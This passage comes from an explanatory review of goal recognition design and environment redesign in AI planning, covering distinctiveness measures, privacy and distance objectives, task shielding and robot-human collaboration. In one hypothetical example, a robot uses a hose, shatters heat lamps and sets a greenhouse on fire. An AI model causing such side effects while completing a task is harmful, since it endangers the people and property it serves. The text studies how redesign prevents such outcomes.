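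They also proved that the pruned search always finds the best redesign if three conditions hold. The changes must have the same effect in any order, a sequence that breaks a constraint must stay unacceptable even if the designer extends or reorders it, and no change may create a new ambiguous path. Removals and conditioning meet these conditions if the agent's costs stay the same. The guarantee doesn't extend to adding actions, because a new shortcut might be ambiguous.

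### Agents that take longer routes

All the results so far assume that the agent is optimal. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) allows for agents that depart from optimal plans, either naively or on purpose. The designer now needs a suboptimality bound, the most by which it expects an agent's plan to exceed the optimal cost.

Suppose a passenger in the airport hall may take up to two extra steps, so a route can have at most 8 moves. A sequence of moves is ambiguous if the passenger could still reach either gate within that limit. The cell (2,4) is two moves from each gate, so a passenger can spend 6 moves getting there and still reach either one, for example by stepping left, stepping back and then going up four times. No other cell allows a longer ambiguous walk, so wcd is 6.

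The barrier at the entrance doesn't change this. A passenger can walk around it by going left, up and right, then up three more times, which also takes 6 moves and ends at (2,4). The redesign lowered wcd from 4 to 0 for optimal agents, but it doesn't lower wcd for agents who may take two extra steps.

An observer who relies on the barrier may also draw the wrong conclusion. If a passenger bound for G2 absent-mindedly steps left, an observer who assumes optimal behaviour will conclude that the goal is G1. The wcd of 0 does not account for this error because it is calculated only for optimal agents.

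In 2019, Keren and colleagues reported that three barriers reduce wcd to 0 for agents with two steps to spare. On this grid, three barriers in a row can do this by closing the upward moves from (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), provided that agents never retrace a step. If an agent can step left and straight back, its goal stays ambiguous for two moves despite the barriers. To prevent this, the designer would also have to remove the moves that lead back to the start from either side. Both designs take away almost all of the passengers' choice among shortest routes, leaving only one to each goal, along the bottom row and up the side of the hall.

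The compilation computes wcd for such agents by giving each copy a counter that limits its total cost. In the 2019 experiments, a tolerance of three extra steps raised the average wcd from 1.2 to 8.5 in a benchmark about moving goods between depots, from 1.1 to 4.9 in one about computer intrusion, and only from 10.1 to 12.1 in grid navigation. The effect depends heavily on the environment, but an environment where optimal agents reveal their goals almost immediately can become very ambiguous when agents take a few extra steps.

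### Actions that the observer cannot see

An agent can also stay unrecognised because the observer misses some of its actions. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2016), in *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions*, give the example of a truck that starts at location 1 and carries objects between three locations. Objects A and B are at location 1 and object C is at location 2. The driver has one of two goals:

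- take A to location 2, and B and C to location 3;
- take A to location 3, and C to location 1.

If the observer sees everything, wcd is 1. An optimal driver with either goal may load A first. The driver then either loads B, which reveals the first goal, or drives to location 2, which reveals the second.

Now suppose a roof covers the loading areas, so the observer sees the truck's journeys but not the loading and unloading. For both goals, the truck drives from location 1 to location 2, then to location 3. Only the return to location 1 shows that the driver has the second goal. A driver with the first goal can finish all 8 actions without revealing it, because the observer can't distinguish a driver who has finished from one who is still unloading. One sensor that registers when the driver loads object B brings wcd back from 8 to 1. Removing actions is not an option here, because any removal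 would raise the cost of a goal.

Unlike a barrier, a sensor improves recognition without altering the agent's plans, at least if the agent doesn't know or care about the sensor. The designer has then influenced only the observer's knowledge. The two can also work together. In a version of the airport hall where the observer can't see some of the cells near the entrance, the barrier lowers wcd only to 1, since a passenger can take the first step to the side unseen. Adding a sensor in the cell to the right of the entrance lowers it to 0, because a step to the right now triggers the sensor and a step to the left is already visible.

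To compute wcd in these cases, Keren and colleagues changed the condition for the discount. The two copies now receive it whenever the observer would see the same thing from both, even if their actions differ. One copy also receives the discount for actions that the observer doesn't see. The result may depend on which goal that copy has, so the program has to check each pair of goals twice, switching the copies' goals the second time. In the truck example, the longest ambiguous sequence has 8 actions for the first goal and 5 for the second.

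Hiding 20% of the actions at random had a limited effect in the experiments, raising the average wcd from 10.36 to 11.10 in grid navigation and from 2.06 to 2.82 in the block-stacking problems. Hiding all the loading and unloading in a set of delivery problems had a larger effect, raising it from 3.77 to 4.87. Four sensors then lowered the average to 3.9, four removals to 3.8, and the best mixture of four changes to 3.34. The mixture brought wcd below its original 3.77 because it also removed some of the ambiguity that existed before any actions were hidden.

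Sensors can also be imprecise. One might report only which part of the hall a passenger has entered, or sometimes name the wrong part. The 2019 framework covers both cases and lets the designer refine a sensor so that it identifies an action uniquely. Keren and colleagues prove that such refinements never increase wcd, but that better sensors alone can't reduce it below its value for an observer who sees everything. Any ambiguity that remains for such an observer comes from the plans themselves, so the designer can reduce it only by changing what agents do.

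### Actions with random outcomes

A robot's wheels may slip, so an action doesn't always have its intended effect. *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes* (Wayllace, Hou and colleagues, 2016) extends the framework to such cases. If each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, the robot needs 1/0.9 attempts per step on average. It could slip any number of times in a row, so an ambiguous run has no maximum length. The paper therefore redefines wcd as the largest *expected* cost before the agent reveals its goal. On the grid, that is the expected cost of four successful upward moves, 4/0.9, or about 4.44.

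They tested the idea on 16 problems with this slipping rule, allowing the designer to block at most two actions. Blocking actions lowered wcd in eight of them, for example from 12.22 to 8.89 in one grid with locks and keys. In two of the others, they confirmed that each goal had only one optimal way to pursue it, so blocking anything would have made the agent worse off. The computation was slow, and one problem on a ten-by-ten grid took almost 32 hours even with their faster version of the search. They argue that this isn't a major concern because the designer does the calculation in advance, but it does rule out frequent redesign of large environments.

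A barrier reveals less about an agent's goal when the agent can slip in the wrong direction than when it can only fail to move. In a 2020 survey, Keren and colleagues imagine an airport hall in which an agent reaches the intended cell 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in a random neighbouring cell. With the barrier in place, the only cells next to the entrance are on the left and the right, so an agent that means to go left ends up on the right 20% of the time. If both goals are equally likely beforehand and the observer sees only where the agent ends up, a first step to the right makes G2 80% likely rather than certain.

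*New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) points out that the 2016 definition doesn't match the intuitive idea of the longest expected run before the goal is clear, and replaces it with an *all-goals* version. The earlier definition compares goals two at a time, which can underestimate ambiguity when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent bound for goal A might slip into either of two places. In one, its next action also fits goal B, and in the other it also fits goal C. The agent's goal is ambiguous in both places, but comparing A with only B or only C misses one of them.

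In *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (2020), Wayllace, Keren and colleagues combined random outcomes with an observer who can't see every action or tell every state apart. This setting is closer to a real security camera watching a crowd, but they describe their experiments as preliminary.

### Agents that lack information, and redesign while the agent acts

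When an agent knows less about the environment than the designer does, the designer can also influence it by giving it information. Keren, Xu and colleagues called this *information shaping* in 2020. According to a survey by Keren and colleagues from the same year, the agent in this setting plans from incomplete information and does not consider that it is being observed. The designer knows everything and reveals selected facts that will lead the agent to behave more distinctively.

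Suppose the passage straight ahead of the airport entrance is a dead end three cells long, but passengers can't see this until they reach the end. A passenger who tries it walks three cells up and three cells back, and these 6 moves are the same whichever of the two gates the passenger is heading for. If the airport puts up a sign at the entrance marking the passage as a dead end, passengers turn left or right at once. The sign lowers the number of ambiguous moves from 6 to 0 without blocking any path.

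Unlike the screen that looks like a wall, this sign is true, and it saves passengers a wasted walk. But in information shaping, the designer chooses which facts to share by how well they help the observer recognise the agent's goal. Sometimes an agent reveals its goal soonest when it doesn't know about a convenient shortcut, so the designer has a reason not to mention it. Leaving it out helps the observer at the agent's expense, even though everything the agent is told is true.

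So far the designer has made all its changes before the agent arrives, but it could also wait and respond to what the agent does. On the grid, a designer with a movable barrier could leave the hall open at first. Passengers who turn on their first move reveal their goals anyway. If a passenger goes up instead, the designer closes the next upward passage, and the passenger has to turn on the second move. The longest ambiguous walk is now one move instead of none, but the hall stays open for everyone who turns on the first move. However, the designer has to react within a single move, and in a less symmetrical building a late barrier might force the passenger into a detour.

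*Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, 2021) studies redesign when the observer can intervene while the agent is acting. The 2020 survey describes earlier work on related interventions. Bisson and colleagues let the observer change a feature of the environment to provoke an opponent into a revealing response, which requires the observer to know how the opponent would react. Shvo and McIlraith have the observer look for *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. If a goal's landmark is absent when it should be present, the observer can rule that goal out. Mirsky and colleagues let the observer ask the agent the questions whose answers would be most informative. When the survey appeared, nobody had combined advance redesign with intervention while the agent acts. A designer would presumably want both, using barriers for the common ambiguities and interventions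 for the rare ones.

### Worst case and typical case

One objection to wcd is that it describes the most ambiguous agent, who may be very unusual. Of the fifteen shortest routes to G1, only one goes up four times before turning. Five routes turn immediately, four turn after one upward move, three after two and two after three. If passengers choose among the fifteen routes at random, the average number of ambiguous moves is

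(5 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 15 = 20/15,

or about 1.3. The hall is much easier to read on an ordinary day than its wcd of 4 suggests, so a barrier there might bring less benefit than the drop from 4 to 0 implies.

The average, however, depends on how passengers choose their routes. Suppose that instead of picking a whole route at random, they toss a coin at each cell where both going up and turning are optimal. Half then turn immediately, and the average number of ambiguous moves is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 0.9. Worst-case distinctiveness is 4 under both assumptions, because it depends only on which plans are possible, not on how often agents choose each one.

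Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh responded with a second measure, *expected-case distinctiveness*, which weights each possible goal by its probability of being the true one. This weighting can reverse the designer's choice. In the covered depot, the longest ambiguous sequence has 8 actions for the first goal and 5 for the second. Suppose the designer can shorten either the first goal's sequence from 8 to 5 or the second's from 5 to 2, but not both. The first change lowers wcd from 8 to 5, while the second leaves it at 8. But if nine in ten drivers have the second goal, the weighted average is 5 after the first change and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 after the second.

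The better measure depends on the consequences of recognising a goal late. A warehouse that prepares the right dock for each truck loses a little time with every late recognition, so it should use the average and choose the second change. A security service worried about the one driver in ten has good reason to choose the first.

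## What else can a redesign make an agent do?

In goal recognition design, the designer always wants to learn the agent's goal early, but Pozanco and colleagues let the designer choose the objective. Their redesign problem consists of an environment, a suboptimality bound *b* and any score that the designer wants to raise or lower. If *b* is 1, the agent follows only optimal plans, and if *b* is 1.5, it may follow any plan that costs up to 50% more than the best one.

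As in Keren and colleagues' version, every goal has to stay reachable, and the designer breaks ties by removing as few actions as possible. But Pozanco and colleagues let each goal's optimal cost change, which affects several of their results.

They define eight objectives and illustrate each on the five-by-five grid. For the last four, the agent is heading for G1 and the designer cares how close it comes to G2.

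| Objective | What the designer does | Score before | Score after | Moves removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal transparency | Minimise the longest opening that fits two goals | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Plan transparency | Minimise the longest opening that two plans share | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Goal privacy | Maximise the number of opening moves that never reveal the goal | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan privacy | Maximise the shortest opening that two plans share | 0 | 4 | 4 |
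| Minimum average distance | Keep the agent close to G2 on average | 5 | 3.86 | 2 |
| Maximum average distance | Keep it far from G2 on average | 5 | 6.14 | 2 |
| Minimum maximum distance | Never let it get very far from G2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Maximum minimum distance | Never let it get very close to G2 | 2 | 6, as reported | 2 |

### Revealing the plan as well as the goal

Goal transparency is goal recognition design under another name. Its score is wcd, which in symbols is

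wcd = max over pairs of goals of max{ *n* : Πₙ(G′) ∩ Πₙ(G″) ≠ ∅ },

where Πₙ(G) is the set of prefixes of length *n* of the plans for G.

Knowing the goal isn't always enough. Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Recognition Design*, give the example of a footballer whose teammate is about to attack. To help, the player also needs to know which side the attack will come from and whether there will be a pass. Similarly, a tutor can guide a student better after identifying the student's solution strategy. The designer's aim in *plan recognition design* is therefore to reveal the whole plan early. The score is *worst-case plan distinctiveness*,

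wcpd = max over pairs of different plans of max{ *n* : π′ₙ = π″ₙ },

where πₙ is the first *n* actions of plan π. Pozanco and colleagues call this objective plan transparency.

The barrier at the entrance to the grid, for example, brings wcd to 0 but leaves five routes to each goal. Two routes to G1 can share their first four moves, one left and three up, so wcpd is still 4. The designer can bring wcpd to 0 by also closing the upward moves from (1,0) and (3,0). Each goal then has only one optimal plan, which the first step reveals.

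Mirsky and colleagues work with hierarchical plans, in which rules break a goal down into actions. In their football example, a player defends by running and then blocking, and attacks either by running and kicking, in any order, or by blocking and then kicking. If the first action is a run, the player could be defending or attacking, but the second action reveals both the goal and the plan, so wcd and wcpd are both 1. Mirsky and colleagues prove that wcd is never larger than wcpd, because an opening sequence of actions that fits two goals must also fit two different plans.

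The gap between wcd and wcpd can be large when a goal has many plans. In a disaster management benchmark, wcd was 6 and wcpd was 10, partly because a plan to restore electricity may or may not include a drive to fetch fuel for the generator. In a football benchmark, both were 2. Mirsky and colleagues then looked for rules to remove. In the football benchmark, removing one rule halved both scores, which was the best possible result. In the disaster benchmark, they found no improvement from removing up to four rules. Its 49 rules allow 2⁴⁹ possible sets of removals, far too many to test them all.

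*Goal and plan recognition design for plan libraries* (2019), a later article by the same four researchers, reports improvements of up to 100% and an algorithm about ten times faster than brute force. It often makes sense to try the simpler problem, computing wcd, first. In one set of 100 simulated domains, computing wcpd took about 18 times as long, although the average wcpd (3.89) was close to the average wcd (3.66).

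### Keeping the agent near a place, or away from it

The four distance objectives are about where the agent goes, and they assume the designer already knows the agent's goal. A designer might want a patrolling robot to stay near places where new tasks are likely to come up, or want people leaving a disaster area to keep away from a volcano. Pozanco and colleagues also mention an airport that wants passengers to pass its shops.

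Let *S* be the set of states that the agent could pass through on its optimal plans, including the start and the goal. Let *P* be the set of places that matter to the designer, and let *h*\*(*s*, *p*) be the cost of the cheapest route from *s* to *p*. The objectives use three scores:

- avgD = the sum of *h*\*(*s*, *p*) over all *s* in *S* and *p* in *P*, divided by |*S*| × |*P*|;
- maxD = the largest *h*\*(*s*, *p*);
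- minD = the smallest *h*\*(*s*, *p*).

The designer can minimise or maximise avgD, minimise maxD, or maximise minD.

On the original grid, an agent bound for G1 may pass through any of the fifteen cells in the three left-hand columns. On average, these cells are three columns and two rows from G2, so avgD is 5. Suppose the designer wants to keep the agent closer, and removes the upward moves from (0,3) and (1,3). The agent can no longer enter the top row from the two left-hand columns. Its only shortest route goes up four cells and then west two. The distances to G2 along the way are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so

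avgD = 27/7, or about 3.86.

This matches the score and the number of removals that Pozanco and colleagues report. However, they describe the last two steps as "east" in both the extended paper and the published version. Going east would take the agent to G2, and the distances would end in 2, 1, 0. The distances they list are correct for going west.

The designer can do better with a third removal, the upward move from (2,3). The agent then has to enter the top row in the fourth column and walk back past the middle. Twelve cells now lie on its shortest routes, and their distances add up to 42, so avgD falls to 3.5. The agent's journey grows from 6 to 8 moves. Pozanco and colleagues allowed up to four removals on this grid, so their search could in principle have found this layout, but it tries smaller sets first and may have run out of time. The two-removal layout would be the best one if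 both goals had to stay 6 moves away, as Keren and colleagues require.

To keep the agent far from G2, the designer can instead remove the upward moves from (2,0) and (1,0). The agent then walks along the bottom row and up the left side, and avgD rises to 43/7, or about 6.14.

Minimising the maximum distance can leave the agent more choice. On the original grid, maxD is 8, at the bottom left corner. The designer can lower it to 6 by removing the left moves from (2,0) and (1,1), so that agents on shortest routes never enter the three most distant cells. The minimum is 6 because the agent starts 6 moves from G2. This layout keeps nine of the fifteen shortest routes to G1, while the layout that brought avgD to 3.86 keeps only one. However, its avgD is higher, at about 4.42.

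For the last objective, Pozanco and colleagues report a minD of 6 after two removals, but under the definition two removals can achieve at most 4. The agent ends at G1, which is only 4 moves from G2 on the original grid. To score above 4, the designer would have to make the journey from G1 to G2 longer, even though an agent bound for G1 never makes it.

Removing four moves can raise minD to 6. The designer first removes the upward moves from (2,0) and (1,1), which keeps the agent to the left and bottom edges of the grid and the cell (1,1). This gives a minD of 4, because of the distance at G1. The designer then removes the rightward moves from (0,4) and (0,3). No shortest route from the start to either goal uses those two moves, so agents walk as before, but getting from G1 to G2 now takes 8 moves and minD rises to 6.

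Whether this is a real improvement depends on what makes G2 dangerous. If the agent might wander into G2 after reaching G1, a longer path between them gives some protection. But if G2 is dangerous from a distance, like a volcano, the longer path doesn't help, because the agent is physically as close to it as before. A designer who cares about physical distance should measure it directly or use distances on the original map, so that removing unused paths cannot improve the score.

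### Hiding the agent's goal

A designer may also want to protect the agent from the observer by making its goal harder to recognise. Goal privacy requires every optimal plan to keep the goal hidden, so maximising wcd is not enough. On the original grid, wcd is already 4, the highest any redesign can achieve while both goals stay 6 moves away, but an agent that steps left still reveals its goal immediately.

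The designer can achieve this by adding two removals to the first distance layout, so that the upward moves from (0,3), (1,3), (3,3) and (4,3) are all gone. All agents must now enter the top row at (2,4), so those on shortest routes go up four times before turning left or right. This hides the goal for four moves, and the score and number of removals again match those reported.

Pozanco and colleagues call their measure *worst-case non-distinctiveness*, or wcnd, but they define it in two incompatible ways. In words, it is the length of the shortest prefix for which the two goals' sets of prefixes do *not* differ. Before the agent moves, both sets contain only the empty sequence, so this definition always gives 0. In symbols, it is

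min{ *n* : Πₙ(G′) △ Πₙ(G″) ≠ ∅ },

where △ picks out the prefixes that belong to one set and not the other. This is the first *n* at which the sets *do* differ, which is 1 on the original grid and 5 after the redesign. The scores they report are 0 and 4. To match them, wcnd has to be the largest *n* for which the sets are still identical, or one less than the formula gives. With more than two goals, the score is the smallest value for any pair.

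Plan privacy has the same off-by-one problem. Its score, wcpnd, should be the shortest opening that any two plans share:

wcpnd = min over pairs of different plans of max{ *n* : π′ₙ = π″ₙ }.

This differs from wcpd only in taking the minimum over pairs instead of the maximum. In plan transparency, the designer makes the longest shared opening as short as possible, and in plan privacy it makes the shortest shared opening as long as possible. On the grid, the same four removals achieve both kinds of privacy because they leave only one optimal plan for each goal.

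The "privacy" here is limited. An observer who knows the layout can't tell where the agent will end up, but knows exactly where it will be after each of the first four moves. This protects someone who wants to conceal a destination, such as a patient going to a particular clinic, but not someone trying to avoid being intercepted on the way.

The layout does work well even when agents are not optimal. An agent that can take a few extra steps might wander before reaching the top row, but it has to pass through (2,4), two moves from each goal. Until then, an agent bound for G2 can do anything that an agent bound for G1 can. By contrast, the barrier at the entrance stopped reducing wcd once agents could take two extra steps.

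Four moves is the limit only if neither journey may get longer. Suppose the designer removes every upward move into the top row except the one from (0,3). Every agent must then enter the top row at G1. Agents bound for G1 still need 6 moves, and those bound for G2 need 10. The first 6 moves fit both goals, so the observer can't recognise an agent bound for G1 before it arrives. Under the definition of a solution, this layout is better than the four-move layout and requires the same number of removals, although it makes the journey to G2 two-thirds longer.

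### One search for all eight objectives

Because the objective is a free parameter, Pozanco and colleagues needed a search that doesn't depend on any particular score. It has four steps:

1. A planning program lists all the plans for each goal within the suboptimality bound. On the grid, with optimal agents, the list contains 30 plans.
2. The search decides which actions it may remove. For the transparency and privacy objectives, it considers only actions that appear in the list. For the distance objectives, it considers all actions, since removing one outside the agent's plans can still change a distance.
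3. It tries removing each of these actions on its own, then pairs, then larger sets. It discards any set that makes a goal unreachable, and otherwise computes the score.
4. It keeps the best score found so far and every set of the smallest size that achieves it, until it reaches a limit on time, memory or the number of removals.

Listing the plans first saves work in two ways. On the grid, the 30 plans use only 40 of the 80 possible moves, so there are about 91,000 sets of four moves to consider instead of about 1.58 million. The program can also compute wcd by comparing plans in the list, whereas the 2014 method has to solve new planning problems for every set of removals it tries. Mirsky and colleagues also start from a collection of plans, but somebody has to write that collection by hand.

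The search is guaranteed to find the best redesign if it has unlimited time and can remove any action. Pozanco and colleagues argue that this remains true for the transparency and privacy objectives when the search considers removing only actions in the list. Their argument holds only if each goal keeps at least one plan from the list. The layout that hides the goal for 6 moves eliminates all of the original plans for G2, and the new plans aren't in the list, so a score computed from the list alone would miss them.

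They tested the search on 300 environments from five benchmarks, with three to five goals in each. Pairing each environment with each of the eight objectives made 2,400 problems, each with a limit of 15 minutes. For goal transparency, they also ran the 2014 latest-split method. The table shows average times and wcd scores for the problems that both methods improved.

| Benchmark | Time, 2014 method | Time, general search | wcd before | wcd after, 2014 method | wcd after, general search |
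|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 63.7 s | 1.0 s | 5.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Depots | 69.0 s | 1.0 s | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Grid navigation | 345.0 s | 8.1 s | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Grid with locks and keys | 119.9 s | 1.1 s | 11.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The general search was roughly 40 to 110 times faster and found redesigns at least as good on average. But the comparison covers few problems. The 2014 method improved only 8 of the 60 grids with locks and keys, and the depots row may describe a single problem, since every standard deviation in it is zero. The logistics benchmark had no problem that both methods improved.

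Despite its speed, the search found a better redesign for only about 16% of the transparency and privacy problems and 27.5% of the distance problems. A failure could mean either that no better redesign exists or that the search ran out of time. In some grid problems with many optimal plans, it spent the whole 15 minutes listing them and never tried a removal. Pozanco and colleagues had already capped the list at 1,000 plans, so in the largest problems the search was not guaranteed to find the best redesign.

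They suggest the distance objectives are easier because removing one or a few actions may be enough to change how far apart the goals are. This is plausible, but it also means some of the improvements may come from lengthening paths the agent never uses, as on the grid.

When the search improved a problem, the size of the gain varied a lot by objective. It reduced the average distance by only 2 to 7%, depending on the benchmark, and increased the minimum distance by 1.1 to 1.7 on average. In logistics, it raised goal privacy from 0 to 10 moves, so agents that could have revealed their goals immediately had to keep them hidden for ten moves. It also returned an average of 14.35 equally good redesigns per improved problem, and as many as 960, so a designer can choose among them for reasons that an auditor might want to know.

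All of these experiments used optimal agents, so they don't show whether the method would remain fast for agents that take detours. The definitions allow longer plans, but a larger bound means more plans to list, and listing them was already the bottleneck in some problems.

### Changes other than removing actions

The search also only removes actions, although Pozanco and colleagues hope to let designers add or remove objects and facts in the starting state. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses a broader definition, in which the designer can change actions' preconditions, effects and costs, as well as the starting state, the goal and the robot itself. The designer again chooses the score, but weighs it against the cost of the changes. Pozanco and colleagues use the number of changes only to break ties, so a tiny gain in the score justifies any number of removals within the limit.

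The same book uses this framework to make a robot's behaviour easier for people to understand. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) has the related objective of bringing the outcome of a robot's plan closer to what a person expected. For example, a robot told to clear a table might put the plates on the floor, which satisfies the instruction but would surprise the person who gave it. A rack next to the table could make the expected outcome the easiest one for the robot to achieve. None of the eight objectives covers this, because they score the agent's route rather than the state of the world when the agent has finished.

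Sometimes a designer wants to make an outcome impossible. Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, study how to edit actions so that nobody can reach a flawed state. In their example, a company's approval process lets staff submit an application, escalate it because of concerns about the client, and then approve it directly. The application is then both escalated and approved, which should never happen. One repair is to allow direct approval only for clients marked as safe. In general, the designer may add a precondition to an action, remove an effect that makes something true, or add an effect that makes something false.

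The simplest method tested picks one fact that the flawed state requires and stops every action from making it true. This method worked on all 90 test problems, but on the synthetic ones it made about 48% more edits than necessary. A breadth-first search guarantees the fewest edits, but it solved only 42 of the 90 problems within the half-hour limit.

A shielding solution only has to make the flawed state unreachable, so it may block legitimate outcomes too. Redesign has the opposite weakness, because every goal has to stay reachable and the designer can't rule anything out. For example, the simplest shielding method could repair the approval process by making direct approval never approve anything. In a block-stacking problem, some edits required a block to be on top of itself before the agent could act, which disables the action. Pozanco and colleagues point out that the designer can prevent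 such edits by restricting which changes are allowed. To keep the process useful as well as safe, a designer would need to specify which states must stay reachable and which must be unreachable.

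## What has redesign been used for, and does it work on people?

Most of the uses researchers suggest for redesign haven't gone beyond simulations. Keren and colleagues' 2020 survey of goal recognition design listed intrusion detection, computer games and human-robot collaboration as "potential applications". The works they cite for these uses are about recognising goals in a given environment, not changing it. They thought the theory was developed enough for researchers to start exploring real uses, but that this would take methods that can handle many more behaviours and designs.

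| Use | Example of a redesign | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| Smart homes | Move furniture so that a system notices sooner when a resident is heading for a hot oven | Proposal only |
| Websites and shops | Add badges, coupons or reminders | Proposal only |
| Intrusion detection | Restrict what a user can do on a network | Planning benchmark |
| Computer games | Move the pots and ingredients in *Overcooked* | Simulated players |
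| Human-robot collaboration | Take away a tool that the robot might misuse | Planning benchmarks |
| Airport security | Put up barriers | Online workers in small mazes |

None of the studies behind this table reports a redesign in regular use.

Designers with very different aims can use the same methods. In a smart home, the system might track a resident with a physical or mental disability so that it can help with daily tasks and warn of hazards. The resident lives with the new layout every day, so keeping ordinary journeys as short as before matters more there than in an airport hall that a passenger crosses once. An intruder on a network has good reason to take a roundabout route, because a few extra steps can keep a goal hidden for much longer, as the earlier results on computer intrusion showed. A design that works on honest users may therefore miss intruders.

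Keren and colleagues point out that a low wcd gives a cooperative agent less need to explain itself or to behave in an unnaturally obvious way to be understood.

### Making a robot do what people expect

*Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* describes a person who asks a robot to water plants that sit under heat lamps. The person expects the robot to use a watering can and doesn't know that it can use a hose. The robot picks up a nearby hose and splashes the lamps, which shatter and set the greenhouse on fire. A designer could have prevented this by removing the hose, moving the watering can closer to the robot, or covering the lamps.

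The paper measures such surprises by *goal state divergence*, the set of facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot reaches. If the person expects "plants watered, lamps intact" and the robot leaves "plants watered, floor wet", both states satisfy the instruction. They differ on whether the lamps are intact and whether the floor is wet, so the divergence has size 2.

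The designer usually doesn't know which plan the person has in mind, so it calculates the largest and smallest possible differences between a plan that would work according to the person's beliefs and a plan the robot could really carry out. If the largest difference is 0, the robot can't surprise the person.

As with latest-split, a planning program can compute each limit by solving a single translated problem. The program builds a plan that fits the person's beliefs, then one that the robot could execute, and compares the plans' final states fact by fact. To find the upper limit, it adds a very large penalty for every fact on which the states agree, so the solution with the lowest total penalty is the pair of plans whose final states disagree most. Penalizing disagreements instead gives the lower limit.

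The designer looks for the smallest set of changes that brings the lower limit to 0 and keeps the upper limit within a chosen bound. The search tries single changes, then pairs, and so on. It changes only the starting state, such as where objects are. On five planning benchmarks, it took at most about two minutes per problem and was 1.5 to 5 times as fast as a method that tries possible designs one by one.

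Relying on the upper limit can lead a designer to make a more drastic change than necessary. The robot could fetch the hose from any distance, so only removing it lowers the limit. But if the robot always chooses the most efficient plan, moving the watering can closer might be enough, and the hose would stay available for other jobs. The paper acknowledges this problem, which arises because its limits take into account plans that no sensible robot would follow.

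The method also needs a description of what the person believes about the robot. The paper assumes that the designer has one, perhaps because the person has worked with an older model of the same robot, and suggests that a program could otherwise learn it. If the description is wrong, the designer will match the robot's behaviour to expectations the person doesn't have. Planning benchmarks can't reveal this mistake because the experimenter specifies the beliefs as part of the problem.

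Another option is to ask people to change the space themselves. The paper cites earlier work that did this to prevent side effects, but objects that it takes a lot of human effort. However, the person who moves the hose doesn't need a formal model of their own expectations. Asking may well be easier than modelling for one robot in one greenhouse, but a company that installs the same robot in a thousand greenhouses has more to gain from a reusable model.

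Researchers have also used environment design for *explicable planning*, in which a robot tries to follow a plan that people would expect from start to finish. Goal state divergence is less demanding because it compares only the outcomes. A robot could drive through a flower bed on its way to the plants and still score 0, as long as the bed looked the same afterwards. A designer who cares about the route can add a fact that records whether the robot has entered the flower bed, so that the final comparison includes it.

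### Robots that lead people to reveal their goals

A robot can also influence a person through its own actions in a space they share. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for what they call *critical decision points*. These are situations in which people with different goals would do different things next, so that the next action tells the robot a lot. They score each state *s* by

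*M*(*s*) = the sum, over all pairs of goals, of *D*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ),

where *p*ᵢ gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

Suppose passengers on the airport grid choose at random among the fifteen shortest routes to their gate. At the entrance, a passenger goes up with probability 10/15 and, with probability 5/15, goes left if bound for G1 or right if bound for G2. If *D* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two passengers' probabilities for each move, the score is 1/3. At the top of the middle column, one passenger must turn left and the other right, so the score is 1, the highest possible. The barrier raises the score at the entrance to 1 as well. Goal recognition design creates a critical decision point where the designer wants it, while the robot leads people to existing ones.

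The robot looks several moves ahead, scores possible futures by how informative they are and how much they help with the task, and takes the first step towards the best one. It then observes the person's response and plans again. In one test, a robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. If the robot suspects the meal is a parfait or oatmeal, it fetches a spoon, which both dishes need. The person then has to fetch sugar or salt, which reveals the dish.

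With simulated people, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a wrong move. The new method added 0.7 steps. A robot that chose the action it expected to change its beliefs most added 7.0, and one that worked on the most likely meal at each moment added 11.0. A version that looked for critical decision points but ignored earlier actions added 9.5. The comparison may somewhat favor the new method, because Ghose and colleagues had to adapt the method that added 11.0 steps, which its inventors designed for partners who act at the same time. They also let it look only two moves ahead, while their own method looked four ahead.

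The robot's influence depends partly on the rules of the task. Neither partner can wait or repeat an action, so once the robot has done the steps that many meals share, the simulated person has only steps left that reveal which meal they are making. A real cook could instead pause, tidy up or fetch the wrong ingredient.

Ghose and colleagues also tested a game of hide-and-seek in which the robot tries to catch a player who is following a secret route. The robot briefly shows itself to make the player run towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight. When the player returns to the original route, the robot sees which way they go. In trials with physical robots, the robot caught the player after about 27 time steps. Exploring at random took 39 steps longer, and simply chasing the player took 24 steps longer.

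The physical trials show that the method can run on real machines, but they provide little evidence about how well it works on ordinary people. One of the researchers controlled the hider and followed routes from a list that the robot already knew. A researcher also played the cook in two trials with a real robot arm. The new method added one step in one trial and three in the other, while the other methods added between seven and ten. The method assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. Trials with recruited participants could have tested all of these assumptions.

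### Paying short-sighted people to look ahead

A design that assumes a rational agent can fail completely when the agent is a person. Suppose a designer has 3 points to place on cells to draw an agent to a cell three steps away. If the agent plans ahead, the designer can put all 3 points on that cell. An agent that sees only one step ahead will never notice them, but the designer could have led it there by putting one point on each of the three cells along the way. Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, prove that a designer who overlooks short-sightedness may achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of what was possible.

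They represent an agent's bias by a function *d*(*t*), the weight it gives to a reward *t* steps in the future:

- A standard agent uses *d*(*t*) = γᵗ, where γ is a constant no greater than 1.
- A short-sighted agent uses the same weights up to a certain number of steps ahead, and 0 after that.
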